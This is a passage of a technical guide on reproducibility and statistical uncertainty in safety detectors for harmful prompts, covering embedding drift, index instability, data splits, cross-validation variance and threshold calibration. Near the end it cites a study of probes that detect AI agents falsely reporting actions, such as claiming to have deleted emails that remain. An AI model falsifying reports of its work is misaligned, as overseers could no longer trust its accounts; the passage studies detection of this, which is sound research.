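Cosines make small movements look smaller than they are. A cosine of 0.999999 corresponds to a distance of about 0.0014 times the vector's length, and a cosine of 0.968 to about 0.25 times.

*Valori* (Gudur, 2025) reports the smallest measured differences. Gudur ran the same code on a Windows PC with an x86 processor and a MacBook with an ARM processor, embedding the same sentences with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small open model that produces vectors of 384 numbers. Gudur printed the first five numbers of one vector, and all five differed between the machines by 0.00000003 to 0.00000013. If the other 379 differed by similar amounts, the distance between the two vectors would be about 0.0000014. The operating systems also differed, so the processors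 may not be the only cause.

Gudur proposes rounding each number to a grid with steps of about 0.000015, so that later calculations use whole-number arithmetic and give the same result on any processor. This would not make the two machines' embeddings equal. With differences this small, each number still has roughly a 0.4% chance of rounding differently on the two machines, so one or two numbers in a 384-number vector would typically differ.

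Changing the number format moves the vectors further. Wang and colleagues found that vectors moved 0.00041 from their FP32 positions in TF32, 0.00057 in FP16 and 0.0063 in BF16. TF32, an NVIDIA format, has the range of FP32 and the 10 mantissa bits of FP16, which explains why the TF32 and FP16 distances are similar. BF16 has three fewer mantissa bits, so its rounding steps are eight times as large, and it moved the vectors about 11 times as far as FP16 did.

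There appears to be no systematic study of how much vectors vary in hosted embedding services, only reports from users who chose their own texts and could not see the servers. In one forum thread, a user embedded "hello" 50 times with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 and got a different vector about one time in ten, in one case at a distance of 0.0015. Others in the thread said Microsoft's Azure service did not have this problem, or that its vectors differed from OpenAI's. In another thread, *Does Embeddings have temperature?*, a user made ten calls to the larger text-embedding-3-large, and every pair of vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.999997.

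*Embedding Model Determinism, big difference* reports a much larger discrepancy. When a user embedded the phrase "War Stories On The Path To Least Privilege" twice with text-embedding-3-small, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.968 about a quarter of the time. Another participant posted a language model's analysis, which attributed the result to vectors that did not have length one. The user's numbers rule this out. For any two vectors, the squared distance plus twice the dot product equals the sum of their squared lengths. With the user's distance of 0.2518 and dot product of 0.9683, that sum is 0.2518² + 2 × 0.9683 = 2.000, as it should be for two vectors of length one.

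All the other pairs were identical or had a cosine of 0.9999994. Rounding alone would more likely have produced a spread of values, so OpenAI may have been running two versions of the model, or of its text processing, under one name. If 15% of requests went to the second version, about a quarter of pairs would contain one vector from each version (2 × 0.15 × 0.85 ≈ 0.26). This explanation is a guess from one user's report, and customers cannot confirm it.

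### When a detector's decision can change

If an embedding moves by a distance d, the raw score z from the logistic regression described earlier changes by at most d × ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the classifier's weight vector w (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). The score changes by this maximum only if the embedding moves exactly parallel to w.

Suppose ‖w‖ is 10. The table gives the largest possible shift in z for each measured distance.

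| Change | Distance | Cosine | Largest shift in z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x86 to ARM, estimated from five numbers (Gudur) | 0.0000014 | 0.999999999999 | 0.000014 |
| FP32 to TF32 (Wang and colleagues) | 0.00041 | 0.9999999 | 0.004 |
| FP32 to FP16 (Wang and colleagues) | 0.00057 | 0.9999998 | 0.006 |
| Repeated call, text-embedding-ada-002 (user's report) | 0.0015 | 0.999999 | 0.015 |
| FP32 to BF16 (Wang and colleagues) | 0.0063 | 0.99998 | 0.063 |
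| Repeated call, text-embedding-3-small, worst case (user's report) | 0.25 | 0.968 | 2.5 |
| One space added after "hello" (user's report) | 0.42 | 0.912 | 4.2 |

Suppose the detector flags a prompt when its probability of harm exceeds 50% (z > 0). Switching from FP32 to BF16 could raise a probability of 50% to at most 51.6%, so only prompts very close to the threshold could be classified differently. The worst repeated call to text-embedding-3-small could raise a probability from 8% to just over 50%, so even a prompt well below the threshold could end up flagged.

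Most score shifts will be well below the maximum. If an embedding moves in a random direction in 384 dimensions, its score typically shifts by about 1/20 of the maximum (1/√384). A change of format or model can instead push many embeddings in the same direction, raising or lowering a whole group of scores. This matters if a team sets its threshold in FP32 and then runs the detector in BF16.

This bound holds only if the weights are on the same scale as the embedding. Many detectors first standardise each number in the embedding by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. In a vector of length one with 896 numbers, a typical number is about 0.03. Dividing by a standard deviation of that size makes any movement about 30 times as large before the weights are applied.

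Sahoo and colleagues report far greater sensitivity. They added random noise to the embeddings and found that the area under the ROC curve fell from at least 85% to about 50%, no better than chance. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.02 for each of 896 numbers, so its total length was about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6, and it turned the vector by about 31 degrees, not the roughly one degree they describe. That moves the vector about 85 times as far as the change from FP32 to BF16.

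In another test, they shifted every embedding in the same direction by the same amount. This should add nearly the same number to every score and leave the ranking almost unchanged, but the area under the curve still fell to about 50%. The drop suggests a fault in the experiment rather than a fragile detector. The researchers also caution that real model updates may cause different kinds of drift.

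### Duplicates, clusters and neighbours

Teams also use embeddings to prepare data, where a small movement in one prompt's vector can affect other prompts. They commonly remove near-duplicates by deleting one of any two prompts whose cosine exceeds a cut-off such as 0.95. If each vector moves by at most d, the cosine changes by at most 2d. With the movement of 0.0015 reported for text-embedding-ada-002, only pairs with cosines between 0.947 and 0.953 could cross the cut-off. The usual change is probably smaller. In 100 trials with text-embedding-3-small, a user found that the similarity of one question and one paragraph stayed between 0.824468 and 0.824574. But a user of text-embedding-ada-002 did see documents move back and forth across a similarity threshold.

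Deleting one extra prompt can affect the whole experiment. If the pool shrinks from 5,000 prompts to 4,999, a shuffle with the same seed can produce a completely different order, and therefore different training, calibration and test sets.

Clustering can spread a small change in a similar way. The k-means algorithm starts with a set of random centres, assigns each text to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its texts, then repeats the last two steps. A text almost midway between two centres can switch clusters after a tiny change in its vector, and the switch shifts both centres. This rarely matters when the groups are well separated. But if a team holds out one cluster of attacks to test its detector on unfamiliar material, a switch into or out of that cluster changes the test set.

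Some detectors compare each new prompt with its nearest neighbours in a collection of known attacks. The list of neighbours changes only when two candidates are almost equally close to the prompt, or when the search misses a neighbour.

### Search indexes

An exact search compares the query with every stored vector. This is slow for large collections, so many systems use an approximate index. The best-known type is HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), a network of links between nearby vectors. A search starts at one vector and follows links towards the query, keeping a short list of the closest vectors found so far. It can miss a close vector if no good path leads there. The paths depend on the order in which the vectors entered the index, because each new vector can link only to those already present.

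Suzuki measured this by building indexes from the same 4,977 vectors with two popular programs, hnswlib and Elasticsearch, and running the same 33 queries on each index. For each program, the table shows how many queries returned the same top six results, in the same order, as they did on the first index.

| Operation | hnswlib | Elasticsearch |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild in the same order | 33 | 30 |
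| Insert in reverse order | 5 | 26 |
| Insert in another fixed order | 15 | 27 |
| Insert in parallel | 24–29 | 27–30 |
| Add a document, then delete it | 33 | 30 |
| The same, then merge the index files | not tested | 17 |

Exact search gave matching results for all 33 queries every time. The hnswlib results were so sensitive to order because its default list holds only ten candidates. When Suzuki raised the limit to 100 or more, every rebuild gave the same results as exact search. A collection of 4,977 vectors is small, and a larger one may need a longer list.

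Keyword search can vary too, even though it uses no embeddings. Elasticsearch's keyword ranking changed for 30 of the 33 queries when Suzuki divided the index into three parts. Adding and then deleting a document changed the scores for every query, because Elasticsearch kept the deleted document and still counted its words, but the list of results changed for only one query.

Wang and colleagues found perfect agreement over five runs with every index type they tested, including HNSW. They fixed the random seeds and built each index from the same stored vectors, so their result agrees with the first hnswlib figure in the table. Their result doesn't cover an index that grows as documents arrive in an unpredictable order.

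They also tested a growing collection by adding about 1,980 documents to an index of 7,920. Roughly 80% of each query's original top 50 results remained, and those kept their order. New documents made up 20% of the enlarged collection, so if they were as relevant as the old ones, even a perfect search would have replaced about a fifth of the results. The test therefore mostly measures a real change in the data rather than instability, and an evaluator should record that change as a new version of the collection.

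On Suzuki's new GPU model, the retrieved passages or their text changed for 126 of 776 assessments. The changed vectors explain only part of this, because the software that reads scanned pages also produced different text for ten documents. Each device in his study had about nine assessments, so if the ten documents belonged to ten different devices, the changed text could have affected about 93 assessments.

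### Replacing the embedding model

Switching embedding models changes search results far more than rounding does. Wang and colleagues gave three models the same 5,000 documents and 100 queries, using exact search and FP32. Each pair of models shared only 43% to 54% of their top 50 results, and often ranked the shared ones differently. Qwen3-0.6B-Base is a general language model not trained for search, which may have lowered its agreement with the other two, but BGE and E5, which were both trained for search, still shared only 54%. By comparison, Gudur's rounding grid left 99.8% of the top ten results unchanged.

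Vectors from two embedding models are not directly comparable, even if they have the same number of dimensions, because each model learns its own way of arranging inputs in the vector space. A detector trained on one model's embeddings would apply its weights to numbers with different meanings if it were given the other's. A team that changes models therefore has to embed all its data again, retrain the detector and choose a new threshold. It also has to re-embed any stored collection of known attacks, or the system will compare new queries with old vectors and return poor matches.

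A hosted service can make such a change under an existing name. During Suzuki's study, Google's Gemini service began answering requests for the language model Gemini 3.5 Flash with Gemini 3.6 Flash, while Google's cloud platform still served the older version. Google had documented the switch, and the responses included the new version's name. If an embedding service did the same, a team that recorded only the requested name could see its detector's scores change without having changed its code.

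## Splitting the data and training the detector

Even with identical embeddings, the team in the running example can get a different detector by dividing its 5,000 prompts differently. Training can add more variation, because many networks start from random weights and process the training examples in a random order.

### Preparing the prompts

The team should remove duplicates before it splits the data. If a prompt is in both the training set and the test set, the detector may catch it only because it was trained on the same text. Exact copies are easy to find once the team has normalized spacing and capitalization. Finding paraphrases and lightly edited copies requires a measure of similarity, such as the cosine between two embeddings.

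Copies also turn up across datasets. *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) describes a router, a small classifier that sends each request to the cheapest of eight language models likely to handle it, or to none if all eight seem likely to fail. Developers build routers in much the same way as safety detectors. The researchers trained theirs on five public benchmarks and kept a sixth, Glaive, for testing. They removed duplicates within each benchmark but not between benchmarks, and later found that 24.5% of Glaive's 83,814 records repeated the text of a training record, because part of one training benchmark derives from Glaive. On the repeated records, the models the router chose answered correctly 94.6% of the time, compared with 91.8% for GPT-5.3-chat alone. On the other records, the two were almost equal, at 87.45% and 87.37%.

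Prompts can also be related without being copies. If someone inserts 40 different harmful requests into one role-play template, a random 60/20/20 split would put about 24 of the resulting prompts in the training set and eight in the test set, where the detector could catch all eight by recognising the template. Conversations cause the same problem. For one of their benchmarks, Agarwal and colleagues turned 13,530 multi-step tasks into 25,838 records, one per turn. If a team shuffles such records individually, the second turn of a conversation can land in the training set and the third, with much of the same text, in the test set. Teams can prevent this by giving all related items a shared group identifier and keeping each group in one set.

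Related prompts also provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. If each group in the test set has m prompts, and results within a group have correlation r, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)r). With 200 harmful test prompts in 20 groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.9.

Next, the team stratifies the data, which means keeping the same proportions in every set. Stratifying by class alone may leave rare types of harm unevenly spread. If 50 of the 1,000 harmful prompts concern weapons, a random fifth of the harmful prompts would contain 10 on average, but could easily contain 6 or 14. Splitting each type of harm separately gives exactly 10. Groups make exact proportions harder to achieve, because the team cannot divide a group between sets. The team can place the largest groups first, each in the set furthest below its target, and then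 fill the gaps with small groups and single prompts.

After assigning every prompt, the team saves a file with each prompt's identifier, group and set, plus a list of the duplicates it removed. Anyone with this file can recreate the split without repeating the random draw.

### Assigning prompts to sets

The simplest way to assign prompts is to shuffle them with a fixed seed, then take the first 60% for training, the next 20% for calibration and the rest for testing. But the seed fixes the order of row numbers, not of prompts. Suppose the shuffle always puts row 3 first. If the file lists prompts A, B, C, D and E, then C comes first. If someone adds a prompt at the top of the file, row 3 becomes B, so B comes first instead.

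A different row count can also change which random numbers the shuffle uses. Shuffling software commonly draws a random row number and discards it if it is larger than the number of rows left to shuffle. A draw that is accepted with 5,000 rows may be discarded with 4,999, and every later draw is then used for a different step of the shuffle.

A software update can also change the split that a given seed produces. Python guarantees that its basic random generator will keep producing the same sequence from the same seed, but the guarantee does not cover its shuffle function. NumPy, a widely used numerical library, does not guarantee a stable sequence for its newer generator.

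Any of these changes can move many prompts to a different set. Two unrelated 60/20/20 splits put a prompt in the same set only 44% of the time (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²). If a change to the file scrambles the assignment completely, about 2,800 of the 5,000 prompts change sets, and only about 40 of the 200 harmful test prompts stay in the test set.

Hashing avoids this. The hash of a prompt's identifier looks random but never changes. The team scales it to a number between 0 and 1, then puts the prompt in the training set if the result is below 0.6, in the calibration set if it is between 0.6 and 0.8, and in the test set otherwise. Adding or deleting a prompt doesn't move any of the others to a different set. Agarwal and colleagues used hashes of query identifiers to split their validation data in half, using one half to calibrate probabilities and the other to choose thresholds.

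Row numbers are poor identifiers to hash because they change when the file does. Python's built-in hash function gives different values for the same text each time the program starts, so a fixed function such as SHA-256 is safer. Hashing the group identifier keeps related prompts together. Hashing gives only approximate set sizes. Even without groups, the number of harmful test prompts would have a standard deviation of about 13 around its average of 200.

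A team can also use a fixed split that someone else has published, or make several splits. In k-fold cross-validation, the team divides the data into k equal parts, called folds, and trains k detectors, testing each on a different fold.

| Method | Effect of adding or removing one prompt | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded shuffle | can move most prompts | quick experiments | depends on file order and software |
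| Hash of an identifier | other prompts stay put | datasets that grow | approximate set sizes |
| Fixed published split | none while the lists stay fixed | comparing different teams' detectors | developers can tune to the test set |
| Repeated random splits | can change every split | measuring variation between splits | the splits overlap |
| Cross-validation | can change the folds | small datasets | its variance is hard to estimate |

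### When duplicate removal is unstable

Small changes in the embeddings can push a pair of prompts across the cut-off for near-duplicates. A pool of 5,000 prompts contains about 12.5 million pairs. Even if only one pair in a million is close enough to the cut-off to cross it, about a dozen pairs are uncertain.

Each of these pairs can also affect whether other prompts are kept. Suppose software reads prompts A, B and C in order and keeps a prompt only if its cosine with every prompt already kept is at most 0.95. A and B have a cosine of 0.951, B and C of 0.96, and A and C of 0.90. The software keeps A, drops B and keeps C. If the cosine of A and B falls to 0.949 on the next run, the software keeps A and B and drops C. Both runs keep two prompts, so checking the row count would not reveal the change. With the original cosines, if the software reads B first, it keeps only B.

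Hashing limits the effect of an extra deletion to that one prompt, unless the team also uses the embeddings to form groups. If it does, a single pair that crosses the cut-off can join two large groups and move one of them into another set. The team should therefore run duplicate removal and grouping once, save the results, and reuse them even if it recomputes the embeddings.

### How much the result depends on the split

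Suppose the detector's true recall, over all the harmful prompts that people might write, is 0.90. With 200 harmful test prompts, the standard error of the measured recall is √(0.9 × 0.1/200) = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points. The team could get a steadier figure by repeating the whole process with many different splits and averaging the results, but it would still have only 1,000 harmful prompts. Even if it could test the detector on all of them, the standard error would be √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000) = 0.0095, or 0.95 percentage points.

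*A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026) separates these two parts using the law of total variance. If R is the measured recall and D is the pool of data,

Var(R) = Var(E[R | D]) + E[Var(R | D)].

On the right, E[R | D] is the average recall over all possible splits of one pool. Its variance between pools is the sampling variance, which more splits cannot reduce. The other term is the split noise, the variation between splits of the same pool. In the running example, the total variance is 4.5 squared percentage points, of which 0.9 is sampling variance and 3.6 is split noise. If the team averages recall over J independently drawn splits, the split noise falls to 3.6/J.

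| Number of random splits | Standard error of average recall, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 |
| 5 | 1.27 |
| 10 | 1.12 |
| 50 | 0.99 |
| unlimited | 0.95 |

These figures assume that every detector the team trains would catch the same prompts. If so, five-fold cross-validation reaches 0.95 points with only five detectors because it tests every harmful prompt exactly once, whereas five random splits test some prompts several times and miss others. Repeating the cross-validation with new folds would then add nothing. Detectors do differ in practice, but further repetitions still tend to add little. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* cites Burman's 1989 result that, for a bias-corrected form of cross-validation, the number of repetitions affects only a term that shrinks with the square of the sample size.

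Real errors are usually larger than those in the table because changing the training data also changes the detector. Choosing the threshold adds more variation, which the next section covers.

Some published results rest on a single split. In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, Messoudi and Mansar (2026) tested a detector much like the one in the running example, a logistic regression on embeddings from a fixed model. They split each of six datasets once, with one seed, stratifying by label. The smallest test set, from a benchmark of AI agents' recorded actions, had 131 safe records. The detector allowed 67.9% of them under the most cautious method of choosing a threshold. This figure has a standard error of about 4.1 points from the choice of test records alone. A single split cannot show how much the figure would change if different records were used to train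 the detector or set its threshold.

### Why overlapping splits are not independent

The results from 50 splits are not independent, because the splits reuse the same prompts. Any two test sets share about a fifth of their prompts, and any two training sets share about 60%. Dividing the standard deviation of the results by √50, as if the splits were separate experiments, therefore underestimates the standard error. In the running example, the standard deviation between splits is √3.6 = 1.90 points, so this calculation gives a standard error of 0.27 points. The correct value is 0.99 points, almost four times as large.

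Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, pointed out in 1999 that most significance tests then in use ignored the variation that comes from the choice of training set. Their best-known correction replaces 1/J with a larger factor:

SE² = s² × (1/J + n_test/n_train),

where s is the standard deviation between splits, J is the number of splits, and n_test and n_train are the sizes of the test and training sets.

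The second term allows for correlation between the results. If each result has variance σ² and any two have a correlation of ρ, the average of J results has variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/J). The variance the team observes between splits is on average only σ²(1 − ρ), because everything the splits share cancels out. Dividing the variance of the average by this observed variance gives 1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ). For their correction, Nadeau and Bengio assume that ρ equals the test set's share of the data, n_test/(n_test + n_train), which turns ρ/(1 − ρ) into n_test/n_train.

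*Constructing Confidence Intervals for 'the' Generalization Error* (2024) defines the training size as the number of examples outside the test set. This fits the running example, because the team also uses the calibration prompts to build the detector. The ratio of test to training size is then 1,000/4,000, and with 50 splits the corrected standard error is 1.90 × √(0.02 + 0.25) = 0.99 points. This is very close to the correct value because the example assumes that training data make no difference, so the correlation equals the test set's share of the data. With a real detector, the correlation may be higher or lower. The 2024 study calls the correction heuristic but uses it because Nadeau and Bengio showed that it performs much better than the uncorrected formula.

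Yoshua Bengio and Yves Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no formula applied to the results of one cross-validation can give an unbiased estimate of its variance for every possible source of data. An estimate is unbiased if it is right on average. For n prompts in folds of m, the variance of the cross-validated average is

σ²/n + ω(m − 1)/n + γ(n − m)/n.

Here σ² is the variance of a single prompt's result, ω is the covariance between two prompts in the same fold, and γ is the covariance between prompts in different folds. With 1,000 harmful prompts in five folds, γ has a weight of 0.8. To estimate γ, a team can average the products of results from prompts in different folds, but the expected value of that average is γ + μ², where μ is the unknown true mean. Subtracting the square of the observed mean doesn't isolate γ, because the expected value of that square is μ² plus the variance the team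 is trying to find. Estimates can still be useful, but they depend on an assumption such as the one in Nadeau and Bengio's correction.

Cross-validation and repeated splits estimate how well a training procedure works on average, but a deployment decision concerns one detector with one set of weights. That detector still needs its own separate test set. The averages may also be slightly pessimistic, because each detector trains on only part of the data. *Optimality of Training/Test Size and Resampling Effectiveness of Cross-Validation Estimators* (2015) notes that a bias correction can deal with this while leaving the variance almost unchanged.

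### Training twice on the same data

The logistic regression in the running example should be almost the same each time the team trains it on the same data. With the usual penalty on large weights, exactly one set of weights fits best, and a good solver gets very close to it from any starting point. Neural networks have many solutions, and several parts of training affect which one a run reaches.

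The router from *Switchcraft* is a typical case. Agarwal and colleagues started with DistilBERT, a published network of 67 million weights, but had to add final layers with about 600,000 weights, which start at random values. Training adjusts all the weights after each batch of 64 examples, so a different order of examples leads to a different result. Dropout also sets randomly chosen numbers in the final layers to zero at each step, which reduces the network's reliance on any one of them. A seed can control all of these choices, but not the order of the atomic additions in the backward pass.

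*Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of atomic additions. The researchers trained 1,000 copies of a graph network, a type of network that works on linked items, to sort 2,708 scientific papers into seven subjects. The only source of variation was index_add, a PyTorch operation that adds numbers in no fixed order. After only ten passes through the data, all 1,000 networks had different weights, although their losses (a measure of how badly they fit the data) were similar. When the researchers ran the trained networks with deterministic arithmetic, about 16% of the output numbers differed from a fully deterministic reference, by an average of about four parts in a million. Differences this small would rarely change a detector's decision, but longer training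 gives them more chances to grow.

They can grow much larger in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. A small change in the weights can alter one action, which changes the situations the system learns from next. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained simulated cars to drive while keeping the cost of collisions within a budget. They counted a test drive as a catastrophe if its cost exceeded four times the budget. One of their methods gave the car extra reward when an image model rated the scene as safe. They trained it 15 times on their hardest setting and tested each run on 50 drives. The catastrophe rate ranged from 0% to 48% across runs, with a standard deviation of 13.1 points.

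Chance in the test drives explains less than half of that spread. With an average catastrophe rate of about 22%, 50 independent drives would give a standard deviation of 5.9 points. Most of the rest must come from training. Ten runs of the standard method without the extra reward had catastrophe rates from 14% to 60%, so a developer who trained each method once could have concluded that either was far safer than the other.

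The 15 runs came from two sets with the same effective configuration. The set of ten runs had an average catastrophe rate of 19.4%, and the set of five had 27.6%. Even on the four seeds that appeared in both sets, the average rates differed by 11.5 percentage points, so reusing the seeds did not reproduce the results. Tetteh and Fleming estimate that their method lowers the catastrophe rate by 12.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3.2 to 21.8. They consider the direction of the effect detectable but its size imprecise. Part of the reduction may come from cars that barely moved.

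Classifiers usually vary much less. Agarwal and colleagues trained their router with 20 seeds, and its accuracy ranged from 77.33% to 78.99%, with a standard deviation of 0.46 points. Each seed controlled both the starting weights of the new layers and the data split, so these figures combine two sources of variation. The jailbreak detector MTK also used one seed for several choices.

A rough calculation suggests that the choice of test queries accounts for most of the 0.46-point standard deviation. Each test set had about 9,700 of the 97,369 queries, so at an accuracy of 78.3% that choice alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.40 points. This leaves about 0.23 points for everything else, including the training data and the starting weights (0.46² ≈ 0.40² + 0.23²). GPT-5.3-chat provides a partial check, because the researchers did not train it and recorded its answer to each query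 only once. Its accuracy was 75.63% on one seed's test set and 76.17% on another's, and this 0.54-point difference can only come from the split. A later section covers how to separate the sources properly.

The cost of using the router varied far more across seeds than its accuracy did. The standard deviation of the cost was 25% of the mean, because new thresholds were chosen for every seed.

Reporting only the best of many seeds can overstate a detector's accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues picked the seed with the highest validation accuracy, 79.27%. On the test set, the same router scored 78.27%, almost exactly the average for all 20 seeds, so the validation score was high partly by luck. If they had picked the seed with the highest test accuracy instead, they would have reported 78.99% and had no further data to check how much of it was luck.

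*Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) shows that training many times on one split and averaging the scores can do little to make up for a shortage of data. The gain from retraining is the factor by which a team would have to enlarge the test set to get the same precision from one training. With K trainings on a fixed split, it is about K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the results of different trainings. If ρ is 0.8, ten trainings give a gain of 1.22, as if the 200 harmful test prompts had become 244. The gain can never exceed 1/ρ, or 1.25 here. Retraining a fully deterministic method adds no precision.

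### Random, fixed and hard splits

Random splits estimate performance on new prompts like those already in the pool, and repeating them shows how much the estimate depends on how the prompts are divided. A fixed split is better for comparing detectors, because an unusually easy or hard test set affects all of them in a similar way. In *Switchcraft*, the router beat GPT-5.3-chat on all 20 test sets, by 1.4 to 3.1 points. But if developers keep adjusting their detectors after seeing results on the same fixed test set, the detectors' scores on it gradually become too optimistic.

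Neither kind of split shows how well a detector will handle unfamiliar attacks if related attacks are in the training set. To test this, a team can make a deliberately hard split that keeps an entire attack family, source or language out of training. Glaive served as the hard test for the router. On the random test set, the router recognised 56.9% of the requests that all eight models would fail, but on Glaive it recognised only 2.8%. A simple nearest-neighbour method that trailed the router by 1.8 points on the random test set matched it on Glaive. The router's overall accuracy did not reveal these problems, because it was higher on Glaive, where most requests are easy.

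A simulator can reuse training scenarios in a test that appears to use new ones. Tetteh and Fleming tested their driving policies on scenarios numbered 10000 to 10049, but the software mapped every test number back into the pool of training scenarios. They therefore present the results as performance on familiar scenarios.

The result of a hard split depends heavily on which family the team leaves out, and a developer could choose an easy one. The team can reduce this risk by leaving out each family in turn and reporting every result. If recall is 95% on nine equally large families and 40% on the tenth, the average of 89.5% hides the fact that the detector misses most attacks from the tenth.

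For a safety detector, the best arrangement is a fixed test set that keeps related prompts together, plus separate tests on attack families left out of training. The team can then use repeated splits of the remaining data to compare training methods and measure how much their results vary. If detectors take little compute to train, as in the running example, 50 splits are practical. For a large network, the team may only have enough compute for five-fold cross-validation.

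## Setting a threshold on data that could have been split differently

In the running example, the eighth-highest score among the 800 benign calibration prompts sets the threshold. The exact scores of the 792 prompts below it don't affect the threshold, as long as they are lower. A different split would have produced a different threshold, even with the same detector.

### How far the true rate can be from 1%

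A threshold's true false positive rate is the share of all benign prompts people might write that would score above the threshold. The team can't observe this rate but can calculate how much it varies from one calibration set to another.

To see how, replace each benign score with u, the share of all benign prompts that score at least as high. By definition, 1% of benign prompts have a u below 0.01, 2% have a u below 0.02, and so on, so u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Calibrating on n benign prompts therefore amounts to drawing n random numbers from that interval. The highest score has the smallest u, so a threshold at the k-th highest score has a true false positive rate equal to the k-th smallest number. For that number to be x, k − 1 of the others must fall below x and n − k above it, which gives the probability density

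f(x) = n!/((k − 1)!(n − k)!) × x^(k−1) × (1 − x)^(n−k).

This is the Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. Its mean is k/(n + 1) and its variance is k(n + 1 − k)/((n + 1)²(n + 2)). *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the same result for the share of inputs on the other side of the threshold, and *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) traces it to a 2012 paper by Vovk.

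With n = 800 and k = 8, the true rate averages 1.0% across calibration sets, with a standard deviation of 0.35 percentage points. It lies between about 0.4% and 1.8% for 95% of calibration sets, and it exceeds 1% for about 45% of them.

The rate the team observes on its test set varies more, because the test prompts are also a sample. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that the number of false alarms on the test set follows a Beta-Binomial distribution, which accounts for both samples. In the running example, the calibration and test sets each have 800 benign prompts and contribute almost equally to the variation, so the standard deviation of the observed rate is √(0.35² + 0.35²) ≈ 0.50 points. The team expects 8 false alarms on the test set, but could easily see as few as 2 or as many as 17.

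| Benign calibration prompts | k | Standard deviation of true rate, in points | 95% range of true rate | Standard deviation of observed rate, test set of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.1–2.8% | 0.99 |
| 800 | 8 | 0.35 | 0.4–1.8% | 0.50 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.22 | 0.6–1.5% | 0.31 |

The standard deviation is roughly the target rate divided by √k, where k is the number of benign prompts above the threshold, so k matters more than the size of the calibration set. Reducing the standard deviation to a tenth of the target takes about 100 benign prompts above the threshold, which requires 10,000 calibration prompts for a 1% target and 100,000 for a 0.1% target.

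These figures assume a fixed detector, independent prompts and no tied scores. If the detector was also trained on the calibration prompts, their scores will tend to be lower than those of new benign prompts, and the threshold will tend to be too low. If the 800 prompts were 100 groups of eight near-copies, the true rate would vary as if n were 100 and k were 1, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point.

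Ties can make the target impossible to reach. If 30 of the 800 prompts share the highest score, the detector can flag all 30 (3.75%) or none. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, the Beta distribution becomes a bound when there are ties. The false positive rate is no worse than the Beta result if the detector flags only inputs that score above the threshold, though this can lower recall.

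### What happens to recall

When the threshold t shifts slightly, recall changes by the change in the false positive rate multiplied by f_harm(t)/f_benign(t), the ratio of the densities of harmful and benign scores at t. At a strict threshold, benign scores are sparse and harmful scores are often common, so this ratio can be large.

Suppose benign and harmful scores follow bell curves of equal width, with 90% recall at a 1% false positive rate. The ratio of harmful to benign score density at the threshold is then 6.6, so the standard deviation of 0.35 points in the false positive rate corresponds to 2.3 points of recall. This is about as large as the 2.1-point standard error from testing on only 200 harmful prompts. Over the 95% range of thresholds, true recall runs from 84% to 93%. For a weaker detector with 50% recall at the same false positive rate, the density ratio is 15 and true recall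 runs from 38% to 59%.

Real detectors can be even more sensitive. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes (small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations) on records of AI agents carrying out office and shopping tasks. The researchers replayed each record through an open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained logistic regressions on its activations to recognise deceptive reports. The probe for falsification, such as claiming to have deleted emails that were still there, had an area under the ROC curve of 0.979, but its recall depended heavily on the threshold.

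| Target false positive rate | Falsification probe: recall | Any of three kinds of deception: recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 17.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 35.9% |
| 5% | 100% | 74.4% |

If a team calibrated this probe on 800 independent benign turns, the true false positive rate could by chance be 1.8%, and recall would be near 50% instead of 19%. The recall figures are rough because only 37 records contained falsification, so 18.9% means seven of them. The false positive rate is also measured per turn, while recall is measured per record. If turns were independent, an honest agent that took 20 turns would set off at least one false alarm about 18% of the time at the 1% setting (1 − 0.99²⁰).

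### Scores that drift between runs

Even when the threshold stays put, rounding and other changes can move a prompt's score across it. If a prompt scores s in one run and s + d in the next, its decision flips only if the threshold lies between the two scores. That requires s to be within |d| of the threshold, on the side that d moves it away from. About f(t) × |d| of all prompts are in that position, where f(t) is the density of scores at the threshold. Averaging over prompts gives

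share of decisions that flip ≈ f(t) × mean |d|.

The team can estimate the density by counting prompts near the threshold. If 12 of its 800 benign calibration prompts score within 0.25 of the threshold on either side, then 1.5% of them lie in a band 0.5 wide, and the density is 0.03 per unit of score. In the earlier example, the largest shift from switching FP32 embeddings to BF16 was 0.063, and a typical random shift was about a twentieth of that, or 0.003. If every score moved by the maximum, 0.19% of benign decisions would flip. With typical shifts, about 0.009% would. Harmful prompts are often more crowded near the threshold. If 20 of the 200 harmful ones lie in the same band, the density is 0.2, and 1.3% of harmful decisions would flip with the maximum shift and 0.06% with typical shifts.

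Flips in opposite directions cancel in the overall rates, but if all scores shift the same way, the flips all go in one direction and add up. If every score rose by 0.063, the false positive rate would go from 1% to about 1.2%.

The formula works only when the drift is small enough for the density to be roughly constant over that distance. It would fail for the shift of 2.5 estimated earlier for one hosted embedding service. If scores near the threshold drift more than others, as can happen when the score is a probability, the team should take the mean of |d| over only the prompts near the threshold.

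### Freezing the threshold or recalibrating

With a frozen threshold, only drift makes decisions differ between runs. The threshold still contains any error from the calibration sample, but that error is the same in every run, so rerunning the pipeline on the same prompts will never reveal it.

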